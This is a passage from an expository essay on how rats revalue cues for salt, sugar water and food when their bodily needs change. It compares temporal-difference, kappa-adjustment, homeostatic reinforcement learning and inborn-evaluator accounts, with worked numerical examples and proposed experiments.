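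This is difficult to reconcile with Dickinson and Balleine's theory. If the planning system learns the sugar's value from the rat's pleasure at tasting it, preventing the increase in pleasure should also have prevented the increase in effort. The theory could still be right if the experimenters' measure of palatability, which was based on how the rats licked, missed some of what the rats felt. Or the amygdala might receive information about the outcome's value from the reflex system before the reaction shows in the rat's licking. Retasting would then still be necessary, but the rat would not be learning from the kind of pleasure that researchers can measure.

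### Where the retasted value goes

Damage to the basolateral amygdala or the gustatory cortex, the part of the insular cortex that processes taste, makes rats insensitive to changes in an outcome's value. Daw and colleagues treat both regions as part of a wider network that supports planning. To find out whether a rat needs these regions to learn the new value or to recall it later, researchers have to switch a region off temporarily instead of damaging it, either while the rat retastes the outcome or during the test.

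In 2013, Shauna Parkes and Balleine let rats fill up on one food, which lowered its value, and then gave them a choice between two actions. The results suggested that the basolateral amygdala stores the food's new value and that the insular cortex retrieves it when the rat chooses.

In 2019, Melissa Malvaez and colleagues in Wassum's laboratory examined the connections between the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region above the eyes. They raised a food's value by letting rats taste it when hungrier than before. When they silenced the connection from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex during this experience, the rats did not learn the food's higher value. Recalling the value at the test required a different connection, from the medial orbitofrontal cortex. When the researchers stimulated the lateral connection while rats ate the food without being very hungry, the rats later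 worked harder for it, as if they had tasted it hungry.

Malvaez and colleagues found that activity in the basolateral amygdala was also necessary at the test, whereas Parkes and Balleine's rats no longer needed it by then. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether the food gained or lost value, so the amygdala may be needed to recall some values but not others.

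## Formal models of instant revaluation

Several research groups have written equations for how a cue could change in value before an animal tastes the outcome again. To compare them, suppose a rat with normal sodium levels has learned to value the salt lever at −1.3, a figure Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations. The rat then becomes short of sodium, so the salty squirt would now be worth +1.

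With a learning rate of 0.3, the temporal-difference rule moves the lever's cached value 30% of the way toward +1 after each squirt. The value goes from −1.3 to −0.61, then −0.13, then +0.21, so the rat would have to taste the salt three times before the lever became attractive. Even with a learning rate of 1, the rat would need one taste. The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment approached the lever without tasting the salt again.

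### Adjusting a learned value for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value but adjust it whenever the cue appears. The adjustment depends on a number, κ (the Greek letter kappa), that represents the animal's current bodily state. κ is 1 if the state is the same as in training, more than 1 if the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if it has shrunk. The model has a multiplicative version and an additive version:

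W(s) = κr + γV(s′)

W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

W(s) is the pull of the cue, r is the learned reward of the outcome that comes next, and V(s′) is the cached value of whatever follows that outcome. Nothing follows the salty squirt, so V(s′) is zero and r is −1.3. If a sodium appetite sets κ to 5, the multiplicative version gives −6.5, and the rat should avoid the lever more strongly than before. The additive version adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to −1.3, which gives about +0.3, so the rat should approach.

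Multiplying a negative value by a positive number never makes it positive, so only the additive version can describe what happened with the salt lever, and only if κ is greater than about 3.7. If κ were 2, the lever would still be worth −0.6.

A negative κ would let the multiplicative version change the sign, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would also reverse the order of similar outcomes. For example, if three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would give the most disgusting one the highest value. Adding 2.5 to each instead gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which preserves the order.

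The multiplicative version of the model is used for changes that do not reverse a value's sign, such as the effect of amphetamine on sugar cues. Having two versions lets the model fit both kinds of result, but a researcher has to know whether the value changed sign before choosing one. The model also doesn't predict how large κ should be. If the sugar lever is worth +1.3, κ would have to be about 13 for the salt lever to match it, and a researcher could find that number only by fitting κ to the rats' behavior.

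Dayan and Berridge mention a logarithmic version of the formula in their main text, but their appendix gives only the multiplicative one. They write that, with suitable values, this formula can explain experiments on instant revaluation. But it cannot explain the salt lever if κ is positive and the learned reward is negative, because their product is also negative.

*A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) proposes reconciling the two models by giving an outcome more than one attribute. Suppose strong salt water has a good side worth 0.5 and a bad side worth −1.8, for a total of −1.3. If the need for sodium multiplies only the good side by 5, the total becomes +0.7, so multiplication can change the sign. Strong salt plausibly has two sides, since rats with normal sodium levels respond to it with a mixture of licking and gaping.

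In Zhang and colleagues' model, κ adjusts the cue's pull without overwriting what the animal has learned. When the animal no longer needs sodium, κ returns to 1 and the lever's value returns to −1.3. This would help explain why some of the rats' avoidance returned once they had recovered their sodium.

κ also acts only on the outcome that comes next. In the amphetamine experiment, sugar came only after the second cue, so κ had only a zero to multiply at the first cue, and that cue's pull stayed the same. The second cue's pull grew in proportion to κ, which fits the recordings from the ventral pallidum.

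Dayan and Berridge cite related results with outcomes other than salt. When an outcome changes in value, cues that came directly before it are affected immediately, while cues that animals learned about only through another cue change less. If the same holds for salt, a light that always came on before the salt lever should still repel a rat that lacks sodium, even though the lever now attracts it. The Dead Sea salt experiment included no such light, so it did not test this prediction.

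### Why the adjustment needs an identity prediction

So far, the example has applied κ only to the salt lever. The table shows what would happen if a sodium appetite changed the values of all three levers in the same way. The sugar lever starts at +1.3, and the lever that predicted nothing starts at zero.

| | Salt lever | Sugar lever | Lever that predicted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | −1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
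| All multiplied by 5 | −6.5 | +6.5 | 0 |
| Log 5 added to all | +0.3 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Log 5 added to salt only | +0.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| What the rats did | Approached | No change | Ignored it |

Only the fourth row fits the behavior. Zhang and colleagues accept that each appetite must have its own κ, which acts on the relevant outcomes and their cues. They list how the brain matches each κ to those outcomes and cues among the problems for future models.

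Dayan and Berridge argue that the matching requires more than a cached value. To apply the right κ, the brain must know that salt is coming, because a cached value of −1.3 could equally belong to a cue for bitter quinine. It must also separate the reward that comes next from the total value of everything that follows, and know which situation comes after the reward. κ has to depend on the need state both during training and now. An animal that knows what follows what, and how much each outcome is worth in each need state, already has a model of its surroundings.

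With such a model, κ is unnecessary. If the lever always leads to salt, and salt is worth +1 when sodium is low, the planning formula given earlier makes the lever worth +1 the first time it appears. The sugar lever keeps its old value because sugar's value hasn't changed.

Dayan and Berridge therefore treat the κ formula as a shortcut that combines one step of planning with cached values for everything later. Chess programs similarly search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

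This was a change of position for Berridge, a coauthor of Zhang's 2009 paper, which had presented wanting as different from both caching and planning, partly because it fades so quickly. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens makes rats press harder for sugar during a cue of about 30 seconds, but the extra pressing stops when the cue ends, even though the drug is still active. Zhang and colleagues thought it odd that an animal would work out a goal's new value and then abandon it as soon as the cue disappeared. But a planning account could explain this if the animal predicts the sugar vividly only while the cue is present.

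There is separate evidence that Pavlovian cues lead animals to predict which particular outcome will follow. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food and an experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the animal normally learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food. This effect is called blocking. Dayan and Berridge cite a 2011 study in which blocking weakened when the experimenters switched to a different outcome of equal value. An animal that tracked only value would not have noticed the switch, so blocking should not have weakened.

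Predicting an outcome's identity need not involve elaborate thought. Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory brain regions as the outcome, an idea known as stimulus substitution. If the salt lever partly reactivates the taste of salt, an evaluator could respond to the lever much as it responds to the taste itself.

When the appearance of another rat signaled food, however, hungry rats approached and groomed the other rat but did not try to eat it. Their response depended on the cue as well as on what it predicted, so animals do not simply mistake the cue for the outcome.

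### Why revaluation sometimes fails

Animals sometimes keep responding to a cue after its outcome has become worthless, which is puzzling if cues produce identity predictions. The usual explanation is that long training leads animals to rely on cached values. Dayan and Berridge propose an alternative, defocusing, in which the animal still predicts an outcome but the prediction loses detail over time. After enough training, a cue for watermelon might bring to mind only some sort of juicy, pleasant food.

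They compare this to smelling food from a nearby building. A person may feel hungry and want to eat the food without being able to tell what it is. In the same way, a vague prediction can keep motivating an animal after one food has lost its value. Suppose an animal's idea of "tasty food" averages over ten foods worth 1 each. If illness lowers one of them to −1, the average falls only to 0.8. The animal would keep working for that food until it tasted the food again.

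A 2004 study by Peter Holland gives this idea some support. After long training, Holland made a food worthless to rats and then presented the cue for it. The rats went to the food dish less, but the cue still made them work harder at the action that had earned that food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rats had both a precise prediction and a vague one, and that the vague one influenced the action.

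Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that their proposal makes planning and caching harder to tell apart, because a very vague prediction looks much like a cached value. They suggest experiments that combine different needs with different types of reward. A vague expectation of food should make a rat work harder for other foods but not for water, whereas a cached value has no such limit.

They also suggest that defocusing matters less when a bodily need changes an outcome's value than when illness does. Illness adds a new memory that competes with older memories of the same food, while a need may act more directly on the brain's evaluation of it. But a need could still fail to change a cue's value if the prediction became vague enough. If much longer training had reduced the rats' prediction from "intense salt" to "bad taste", a sodium appetite would have had no salt prediction to act on. An experimenter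 could test this by giving some rats many more lever-salt pairings than the original rats had.

Defocusing is a less convincing explanation of why the thirsty rats failed to favor the sugar-water lever. Similar rats did favor it after they had drunk sugar water while thirsty, so training had not erased their knowledge of which action produced which reward.

Dayan and Berridge also extend Daw and colleagues' idea that an animal relies on either planning or caching, depending on which is more certain. To plan an action, a rat has to estimate how likely the action is to produce the outcome, which adds uncertainty that a prediction from a Pavlovian cue doesn't have. The rat might therefore rely on planning for a cue without any retasting, even if it would rely on caching for an action. The rats in the salt and sugar-water experiments could then have had the same kind of knowledge and differed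 only in whether they used it.

### Reward as a return to balance

κ describes how much a need changes an outcome's value, but not why salt should be good for a rat that lacks sodium. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Their theory builds on Hull's idea that animals act to reduce their needs.

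Each bodily condition has an ideal level, or set point. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from all its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵃ)^(1/b)

H stands for the body's current condition, hᵢ is the current level of one substance or condition, and hᵢ* is its set point. The constants a and b determine how quickly drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

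r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With only one need, setting a to 4 and b to 2 makes drive equal to the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for sodium is 100 and a drink of salt water adds 10. For a rat already at 100, the drink raises drive from 0 to 100, so the reward is −100. For a rat at 80, it lowers drive from 400 to 100, so the reward is +300. For a rat at 95, the drink raises sodium to 105, which is just as far from the set point, so the reward is zero. The formula gives all three results without a separate rule for changes of sign.

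Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, if an animal discounts future rewards, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points over time. The result requires discounting, because without it a rat that goes straight from 80 to 100 earns the same total of 400 as a rat that first drops to a dangerous 50, losing 2,100, and then climbs to 100, gaining 2,500. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later gain counts as only 2,000, so the detour is worth −100, while the direct route is still worth 400.

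An animal tastes salt well before its body absorbs it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses the taste to estimate K and calculates the reward from this estimate. This fits the finding that salt in the mouth reduces a rat's salt appetite more than salt delivered through a stomach tube.

But calculating the reward of a taste differs from calculating the value of a cue. In Keramati and Gutkin's basic model, the animal updates a cached value after it experiences the reward. For example, they simulate animals that get a warning cue before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The simulated animals learn to warm themselves in response to the cue, but only over repeated trials. A simulated rat that had learned about the salt lever in the same way would still avoid it the first time it needed salt.

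The theory could produce instant revaluation if the lever predicted the taste of salt and the animal applied the reward formula to that prediction. A rat at 80 would immediately value the lever at +300. This combines homeostatic reward with Dayan and Berridge's identity prediction.

### What the sodium simulations reproduce

Two groups have applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to sodium appetite. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated mice that could drink salt water or do nothing. The mice's sodium level began at 0, with a set point of 50. Both actions started with a value of zero, so the mice chose at random until they had drunk some salt water and found it rewarding. After about 20 trials, they drank on almost every trial. They passed the set point after about 80 trials, and drinking then became unpleasant and lost value.

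Uchida and colleagues' model reproduces how animals regulate their sodium, but it does not simulate the first cue-only test. The simulation had no cue for salt, and the mice had not learned to dislike salt before they needed it. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that preferences take time to change in their model, and that it may need another mechanism to reverse a cue's value at once.

Another of their simulations suggests what that mechanism might look like. Some brainstem neurons hold back sodium appetite, and the researchers represented their effect as a constant subtracted from the value of drinking salt water. The constant affected the animal's choices but not its learning. Removing it made the simulated mice drink more salt water, much as adding log κ raises a cue's value. In principle, this could turn avoidance into approach before the animal tastes salt again. But the constant applied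 to the act of drinking, so the model would still need a way to recognize a cue for salt.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fitted a similar model to a ten-minute drinking test. Rats that lacked sodium chose between sodium chloride and either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. Like the real rats, the simulated rats mostly ignored potassium but drank about as much lithium as sodium, because the two taste alike to a rat. The model also matched Cone and colleagues' finding that dopamine responses shrink over a series of squirts of salty solution.

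In this model, a rat is born with an estimate of how much sodium a salty taste will provide. The first taste of salt is therefore rewarding to a rat that needs sodium, even before it has learned that salt helps. Experience then changes the estimate. Simulated rats that could drink only lithium chloride learned that the salty taste no longer brought sodium, and gradually stopped drinking. Real rats might instead stop because lithium chloride makes them ill, which the model leaves out.

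Duriez and colleagues write that their model accounts for the ideas behind incentive salience, but they did not simulate a cue-only test in a new need state. In the model, an action's value changes only after the simulated rat performs it. Both sets of simulations therefore reproduce behavior that develops as animals taste salt, but not the rats' first approach to the salt lever.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, lists both models alongside other extensions of the theory. In one of the other extensions, sub-agents each learn about a single need and compete to choose the action. This division might help explain why a salt appetite does not make a sugar cue more attractive.

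### A simulation with a cue for salt

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, came closer to simulating the cue-only test. They give the utility of an outcome as:

U = dr − r²/2

Here r is the size of the outcome and d is how far the body is below its set point. In the sodium example, r is 10, so U is −50 for a rat at its set point and +150 for a rat 20 units below it. These are half the earlier figures because the formula uses half the squared distance.

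The model stores the formula's positive and negative terms in separate pathways of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. The "Go" pathway promotes an action and stores r, while the "Nogo" pathway suppresses it and stores r²/2. A greater need raises dopamine, which strengthens the Go pathway's influence and weakens the Nogo pathway's.

van Swieten and Bogacz used the model to simulate Berridge and Schulkin's experiment with flavors that had gone with salt. They trained simulated rats with d at 0.2 and then tested them with d at 2, without letting them learn anything new. With r at 0.5, the formula gives the salt flavor a utility of −0.025 in training and +0.875 in the test. The simulated rats chose the flavor more often when they lacked sodium, so the model did reproduce instant revaluation of a cue.

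There are two reasons for caution. The researchers set a separate value of d for each flavor, so they built in the knowledge of which flavor went with salt. The salt flavor was also only slightly bad in training, so reversing its value is less demanding than reversing the value of a lever the rats had fled from.

van Swieten and Bogacz also tested the additive version of κ against Cone and colleagues' dopamine recordings. Take a cue worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium. If κ rises to 3 when the rat lacks sodium, the cue's value becomes about +0.1. But in rats that had learned about the cue with normal sodium, the dopamine response to it stayed close to baseline in both states. Their own model fits these recordings because rats with little need for sodium learn little about the cue. That makes the lever experiment harder to explain, since those rats had clearly learned about the salt lever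 while their sodium was normal.

### The value that every model assumes

van Swieten and Bogacz found that their simulated rats learned the right values for the two pathways only if their level of need varied during training. Suppose a rat has experienced salt only when d was 0.2, and its utility was −0.025. A good part of 0.5 and a bad part of 0.125 would fit this experience exactly. So would a good part of zero and a bad part of 0.025. When d rises to 2, the first pair gives salt a utility of +0.875, but the second still gives −0.025. Nothing the rat has experienced shows which pair is right.

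The other models have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues' model requires a κ that is large enough for salt when sodium is low. Dayan and Berridge's formula requires the value of salt in a state in which the rat has never tasted it. They note that the formula is accurate only if the brain does not have to learn this value from experience.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning assumes somewhat less. A rat with normal sodium could learn how much sodium a salty taste brings, because salt adds sodium to the body even when the rat doesn't need it. But the rat would also need a sodium set point and a rule that makes getting closer to it rewarding, and Keramati and Gutkin assume both in their equations.

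## Where the new value comes from

The value these models assume could come from inherited circuits that make salt attractive whenever sodium is low. It could also come from generalization, for instance from slightly salty food the animal ate during a mild shortage. The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the need, the taste or the animal's upbringing.

### Inherited circuits that respond to learned predictions

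*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes how an inherited evaluator could work alongside learning. Byrnes proposes that the cortex learns how the world works and produces thoughts, such as "the lever has come out" or "I could press that". Other regions, mainly in and around the striatum, learn to predict what each thought leads to. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem use these predictions to determine whether the animal acts on the thought.

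One of the predictors learns value, meaning how well things have turned out after similar thoughts. Hundreds of smaller ones each learn to predict something about the body, such as a salty taste, nausea or a racing heart. Byrnes guesses that the value predictor takes up about 20% of these regions in rodents, and that each bodily predictor takes up a tiny fraction of 1%.

The inborn circuits cannot access the cortex's model of the world, so their only information about the future comes from the predictors and from direct sensory signals such as smells. They could contain a rule about a salty taste that is about to arrive, but not one about metal levers, which no wild rat ever encountered.

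In the salt experiment, a bodily predictor learns that the lever means imminent salt. While the rat has enough sodium, the inborn circuits respond to that prediction with aversion. When drugs mimic a severe shortage, the prediction stays the same, but the circuits now respond with attraction. The value predictor still predicts a bad outcome because it has learned only from past states, in which the squirt was always bad, so the inborn response must be strong enough to override it.

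The rats that passed the sugar-water test got the new value differently, from drinking sugar water while thirsty before training. Their inborn circuits responded to the drink as good, and the value predictor learned that drinking sugar water is valuable when the rat feels thirsty. The rats later learned, while hungry, that the lever brings sugar water. In the test they felt thirsty and thought of pressing the lever for sugar water. The value predictor assigned the idea a high value, so they pressed.

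Rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty knew just as much about the lever and had the same inborn circuits. But their value predictor had not been trained on the combination of sugar water and thirst, and their bodily predictors gave little sign that a drink was near. Byrnes concludes that the rat's brain contained all the necessary information, but divided between two systems in a way that kept the rat from using it.

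In this account, retasting relies on an inherited evaluator. The inborn circuits are the original source of value in both experiments, and retasting passes their evaluation to a learned predictor that can guide longer plans. Byrnes thinks this part largely agrees with Dickinson and Balleine's theory, in which the rat's pleasure or disgust sets the value it later uses.

The account differs more from Dayan and Berridge's, which describes the salt rats as using a model. Byrnes objects that "model" covers two very different things here. The cortex learns during the rat's life that the lever leads to salt, but the rule that salt is good when sodium is low comes from the genome and predicts nothing.

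### Why distance might matter

Byrnes suggests that bodily predictions fade much faster than value predictions when delays, distractions or extra steps come before the outcome, such as the walk from the lever to the sugar water. The learned value of a distant drink could then motivate the rat even while its inborn circuits received almost no signal about the drink.

Suppose a bodily prediction loses half its strength for every second before the outcome, and a value prediction loses only 5%. Six seconds before a drink, the value prediction would still have 74% of its strength and the bodily prediction less than 2%. These figures are invented, and Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts the future at a fixed rate the way computer models do.

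Byrnes gives the example of a person whose crush has agreed to date them once they find a proper job. Two months later, the person is checking the spelling in a cover letter. The prospect of the relationship still motivates this dull task, but it no longer makes their heart race. Dickinson's watermelon fits the same pattern, since Dickinson went to the market because of the fruit's old value and felt nauseous only at the stall. Byrnes notes that Pavlovian learning is much weaker when even a few seconds separate the end of a cue from the outcome.

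The timing in the salt experiment is harder to explain. The rats approached the lever almost as soon as it came out, eight seconds before the squirt. Byrnes replies that there was no real gap, because the lever and its sound continued until the squirt, so the rat's experience at the start was much like its experience at the end. But the rats' liking reactions came mostly near the end, so they could evidently tell the start from the end. Byrnes allows different bodily predictions to fade at different rates, which could reconcile the early approach with the late liking. Allowing this also makes the theory harder to test, because we could no longer predict from distance alone when a rat needs to retaste an outcome.

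The account better explains Dickinson and Nicholas's finding that rats pressed a lever equally often whether or not pressing had earned them sodium. Byrnes suggests that the walk from the lever to the drink was too long for the idea of pressing to produce a prediction of salt. But the rats had often tasted salt in the chamber, so being there produced a weak prediction of it. Once they needed sodium, the inborn circuits responded to that prediction by encouraging whatever the rats were thinking of doing, and pressing a lever is an obvious thing to think of in a nearly empty chamber.

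An experimenter could test the role of distance by withdrawing the salt lever ten seconds before each squirt. If Byrnes is right, the rats should be much less attracted to the lever the first time they have a sodium appetite. Another group could press a lever that immediately squirts sugar water into their mouths, and these rats should have less need to retaste the sugar water when thirsty. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that predictions of distant salt might just take longer to learn, in which case more training would narrow the difference between near and distant outcomes.

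In January 2026, Byrnes added a correction in which he called this part of the essay oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, the thought of eating one would probably have turned his stomach, even far from the market. Such a bodily reaction to a distant prospect shouldn't happen if all bodily predictions fade quickly. Byrnes still thinks that value predictions generally reach further than bodily ones, but concedes that some bodily predictions reach further than the example suggested, at least in people.

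The correction offers two possible explanations. The brain may have several nausea predictors, some responding to weaker signs than others, and eating the watermelon may have let one set train another. Alternatively, some of the predictors' input signals, such as those from the nose to the amygdala, may occur only in real experience, while others also occur in imagination. A predictor that had learned from the first kind would not have responded until Dickinson was near the fruit, and could then have learned to use the second kind.

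The evidence from rats fits the original version better, because an anti-nausea drug did not make rats more willing to press for sugar water that they had retasted after an illness.

### When sugar water tastes like water

The best evidence for generalization comes from rats that passed the sugar-water test without first tasting the solution while thirsty. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes these experiments by Shipley and Colwill (1996). Hungry rats learned one response for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. In an extinction test, they favored the response that had earned the solution if they were thirsty, but not if they were hungry. Letting rats drink the solution while thirsty before the test did not strengthen this preference.

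The solution contained only 8% sugar, and the rats had water in their home cages. Lopez and Paredes-Olay, like Dickinson and Balleine, suggest that the rats generalized from water to the solution. If so, the rats had in effect retasted the solution before the experiment began, and the result is compatible with incentive learning.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay's own rats had also drunk water when thirsty, but water was apparently too different from the drinks in the experiment for its value to carry over. The rats learned, while they had plenty of water, to press a lever for either a 20% sugar solution flavored with bitter quinine or a starchy solution flavored with lemon. In a later extinction test, when the lever delivered nothing, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already drunk the solution while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the solution again, thirst increased pressing whether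 or not the rats had that experience.

The comparison is suggestive, but concentration affects more than taste. An 8% sugar solution by weight contains about 0.23 moles of sugar per liter, and a 20% solution contains about 0.58. Body fluids contain about 0.3 moles of dissolved particles per liter, so the weaker drink is more dilute than body fluids and the stronger one is nearly twice as concentrated. At first, the stronger drink would draw water into the gut. An inherited evaluator for thirst might therefore assign a higher value to weak sugar water than to strong, even in a rat that had never drunk plain water.

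An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a strong lemon flavor to the 8% solution, which would make it easy to tell from water without making it much more concentrated. If Shipley and Colwill's rats had generalized from water, rats trained with the lemon version should need to retaste it. If the original rats had instead used an inherited evaluator that responds to how dilute a drink is, the flavor should matter much less.

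Rats can also revalue places without retasting the food or fluid they found there. Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe experiments by Perks and Clifton in which rats learned that one place went with food and another with fluid. The rats later preferred whichever place suited their hunger or thirst, whether or not they had consumed that food or fluid in the same state before. Immediate revaluation is therefore not limited to salt. But adult rats have been hungry and thirsty many times, so we can't tell from this result whether they generalized.

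### What the salt rats might already have known

The same doubt applies to the salt lever. Byrnes thinks it is worth checking whether the value predictor could have learned from mild shortages and faintly salty feed that salt is good when sodium is low.

A simple model shows how much the rats would have had to generalize. Suppose a rat values the lever by averaging its memories of salt, giving more weight to those that seem relevant to its present situation:

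V = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is how good the salt was on one occasion, and the weight wᵢ is how relevant that occasion seems now. Suppose the rat remembers 50 squirts worth −10 each and 100 faintly salty meals, eaten during mild shortages, worth +1 each. The squirts contribute −500 times their weight and the meals +100 times theirs. The lever becomes attractive only if each meal has more than five times the weight of each squirt, even though the lever predicted the squirts.

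This requirement is demanding, but a rat could meet it if it treated its bodily state as far more important than the strength of the taste. The rat would also need to have noticed the benefit of salt during those meals, which is less likely because rats that have lost only a little sodium barely drink salt when it is available.

Researchers often cite the rats that drank salt eagerly at the first taste as evidence of an inherited evaluator. This behavior is good evidence for an evaluator that responds to salt in the mouth. The salt lever test requires more, because the evaluator must respond to a prediction of salt before the rat has tasted any. Research on thirst shows that these two abilities can develop separately.

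### Young rats have to learn to seek water

Newborn rats drink more when dehydrated if an experimenter puts fluid in their mouths. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, they can lick, lap and swallow from birth, and their bodily needs begin to control these reflexes soon afterwards. But the summary says they learn to look for water only from experience after weaning.

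In *The Acquisition of an Appetite* (2000), Hall, Arnold and Myers report that newly weaned rats do not seek water when dehydrated, although their bodies have been sensitive to dehydration almost since birth. Rats that were kept from becoming dehydrated early in life were slower to start seeking water. A single experience of water while dehydrated was enough to establish the behavior. In *Experience with Drinking While Dehydrated is Required for Weanling Rats* (2001), Myers and Hall likewise found that the rats had to drink while dehydrated before they would seek water in that state.

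Hunger seems to develop in a similar way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes a 1964 experiment by Moll in which young rats deprived of food for the first time ate much less than they needed, but ate more each time food appeared. In 2002, Changizi and colleagues found that hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before.

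Burton and Balleine conclude that even food and water become attractive through experience. An animal must first connect the taste, smell or sight of food with an internal state that responds to nutrients. Other cues can then signal the food, and a change in hunger immediately affects how the animal responds to them. The change affects goal-directed actions only after the animal has tasted the food again in its new state of hunger.

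These findings partly fit Byrnes's proposal, because the inborn circuits respond to water in the mouth, and one drink while thirsty teaches the young rat to value water at a distance. The findings also strengthen the objection to the salt experiment. One meal during a real sodium shortage might likewise teach a young rat to seek salt, and an experimenter could easily miss that meal.

But the episode would have had to be serious enough to make the rat crave salt, and rats on standard feed can go without sodium for weeks before they crave it. It would also have had to outweigh dozens of disgusting squirts. An inherited evaluator that responds to predicted salt is therefore still the better explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that rats are born ready to drink salt once they taste it.

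### Hungers that rats have to learn

Like salt, thiamine (vitamin B1) is a nutrient that rats must get from food. Without it, they lose their appetite and weight, and eventually die, so we might expect evolution to have given them a way to recognize it.

In 1933, Leslie Harris and colleagues gave rats that lacked B vitamins a choice of foods, only one of which contained what they needed. The rats soon ate mostly the right food when there were only a few to choose from, but they often failed when the selection was larger. The experimenters then gave them only the vitamin-rich food for several days, so that they could feel better while eating it. After this "education", as the experimenters called it, the rats could pick the food out of a larger selection. Their need for this training suggests that they did not recognize the vitamin by taste.

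Later experiments suggested that the rats mainly learn what to avoid. In 1966, Rodgers and Rozin found that rats short of thiamine preferred a new food to their old one, even when the old food now contained thiamine and the new one did not. In *Specific aversions as a component of specific hungers* (1967), Paul Rozin reported that such rats treated their old food much as rats treat food laced with quinine. They spilled it from the dish and ate little of it, but ate a new food eagerly. They still avoided the old food after they had recovered.

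The dislike of the old food outlasted the deficiency that had caused it, as a cached value would. The salt lever, by contrast, lost much of its appeal once the rats had enough sodium, as we would expect if an evaluator was responding to their current need.

Rozin and James Kalat reviewed this work in 1971 in *Specific hungers and poison avoidance as adaptive specializations of learning*. They argued that a rat treats a food without thiamine like a slow poison. It can do this because rats are unusually good at connecting a taste with an illness that begins hours later, and they sometimes learn the connection from a single experience. A delay of even a few seconds would prevent many other kinds of learning. Rozin and Kalat treated sodium as an exception, because a rat that lacks it recognizes the taste at once.

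*Aversion to Food*, an encyclopedia article, suggests that learned aversions may explain preferences for both thiamine and sodium. The explanation is much more plausible for thiamine than for sodium. A learned aversion to sodium-free food could make a rat try something different, but it wouldn't explain why rats lick sodium salts within seconds and largely ignore potassium and calcium.

The thiamine experiments show that rats have no general ability to work out what would help them in a new bodily state, so their success with salt must depend on something more specific. However, the comparison cannot show that this is an inherited evaluator, because thiamine is also harder to taste than salt. Food contains only a few milligrams of it per kilogram, so even a rat with a perfect rule for valuing thiamine could not predict which food contained it.

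### New to the rat, old to its lineage

The rats in the salt lever experiment had probably never been severely short of sodium, but many of their ancestors must have been. Plants often contain little sodium, and an animal can lose a lot of it through bleeding or diarrhea. Ancestors that sought salt as soon as they ran short would have been more likely to survive and leave offspring. So a need state can be new to an animal even though natural selection has shaped its lineage's response to that state for millions of years.

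But neither the rat nor its ancestors had encountered the lever or its sound before, so the rat had to learn what they meant.

Rats' ancestors needed thiamine as well as sodium, but a long-standing need is not enough for selection to produce an evaluator like the one for salt. The body must also be able to detect the shortage, and the animal must be able to detect the remedy. Sodium meets both conditions, because its loss changes the levels of particular hormones and it has a distinctive taste. Rats need many vitamins, and a general tendency to abandon foods that make them ill protects them against several shortages without a separate detector for each.

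An inherited rule also responds to a sign that usually accompanies a benefit, such as a taste. Rats that lack sodium will drink lithium chloride because it tastes salty, even though it makes them ill. Taste was probably a reliable guide for their ancestors, who would rarely have come across strong lithium solutions. Such a rule can work the first time an animal needs it, but it can also mislead the animal when the sign appears without the benefit.

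In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield raise a related problem for theories that treat reward as something the world provides. An apple has a taste, but the animal must work out how good that taste is. They accept that evolution has supplied mechanisms for basic needs such as hunger, but doubt that these can explain everything people value, since a hamburger may lose its appeal to someone who is nervous before an exam or has become a vegetarian.

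Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new set points for goals such as financial stability or moral worth, and then value whatever brings them closer to those set points. If so, some evaluators are partly learned. This may explain how a person can care about things that no ancestor encountered, but a learned set point could not exist before the experience it was learned from.

### Experiments that could decide

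The most direct test would control what rats experience from birth. One group could go through several mild sodium shortages with slightly salty food available, while another never ran short. Before their first severe shortage, both groups would learn that a lever predicts a disgusting squirt of salt. If the value is inherited, the two groups should approach the lever about equally in an extinction test during that shortage. If it comes from generalization, the first group should approach much more readily.

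The results could mislead if the second group had more sodium in their bodies. That may have happened to the rats that had salt solution in their cages from birth and did not respond to aldosterone. The experimenters would have to confirm that both groups drank similar amounts of salt after the lever test, and measure sodium loss during the rats' early lives instead of assuming that ordinary feed prevents it.

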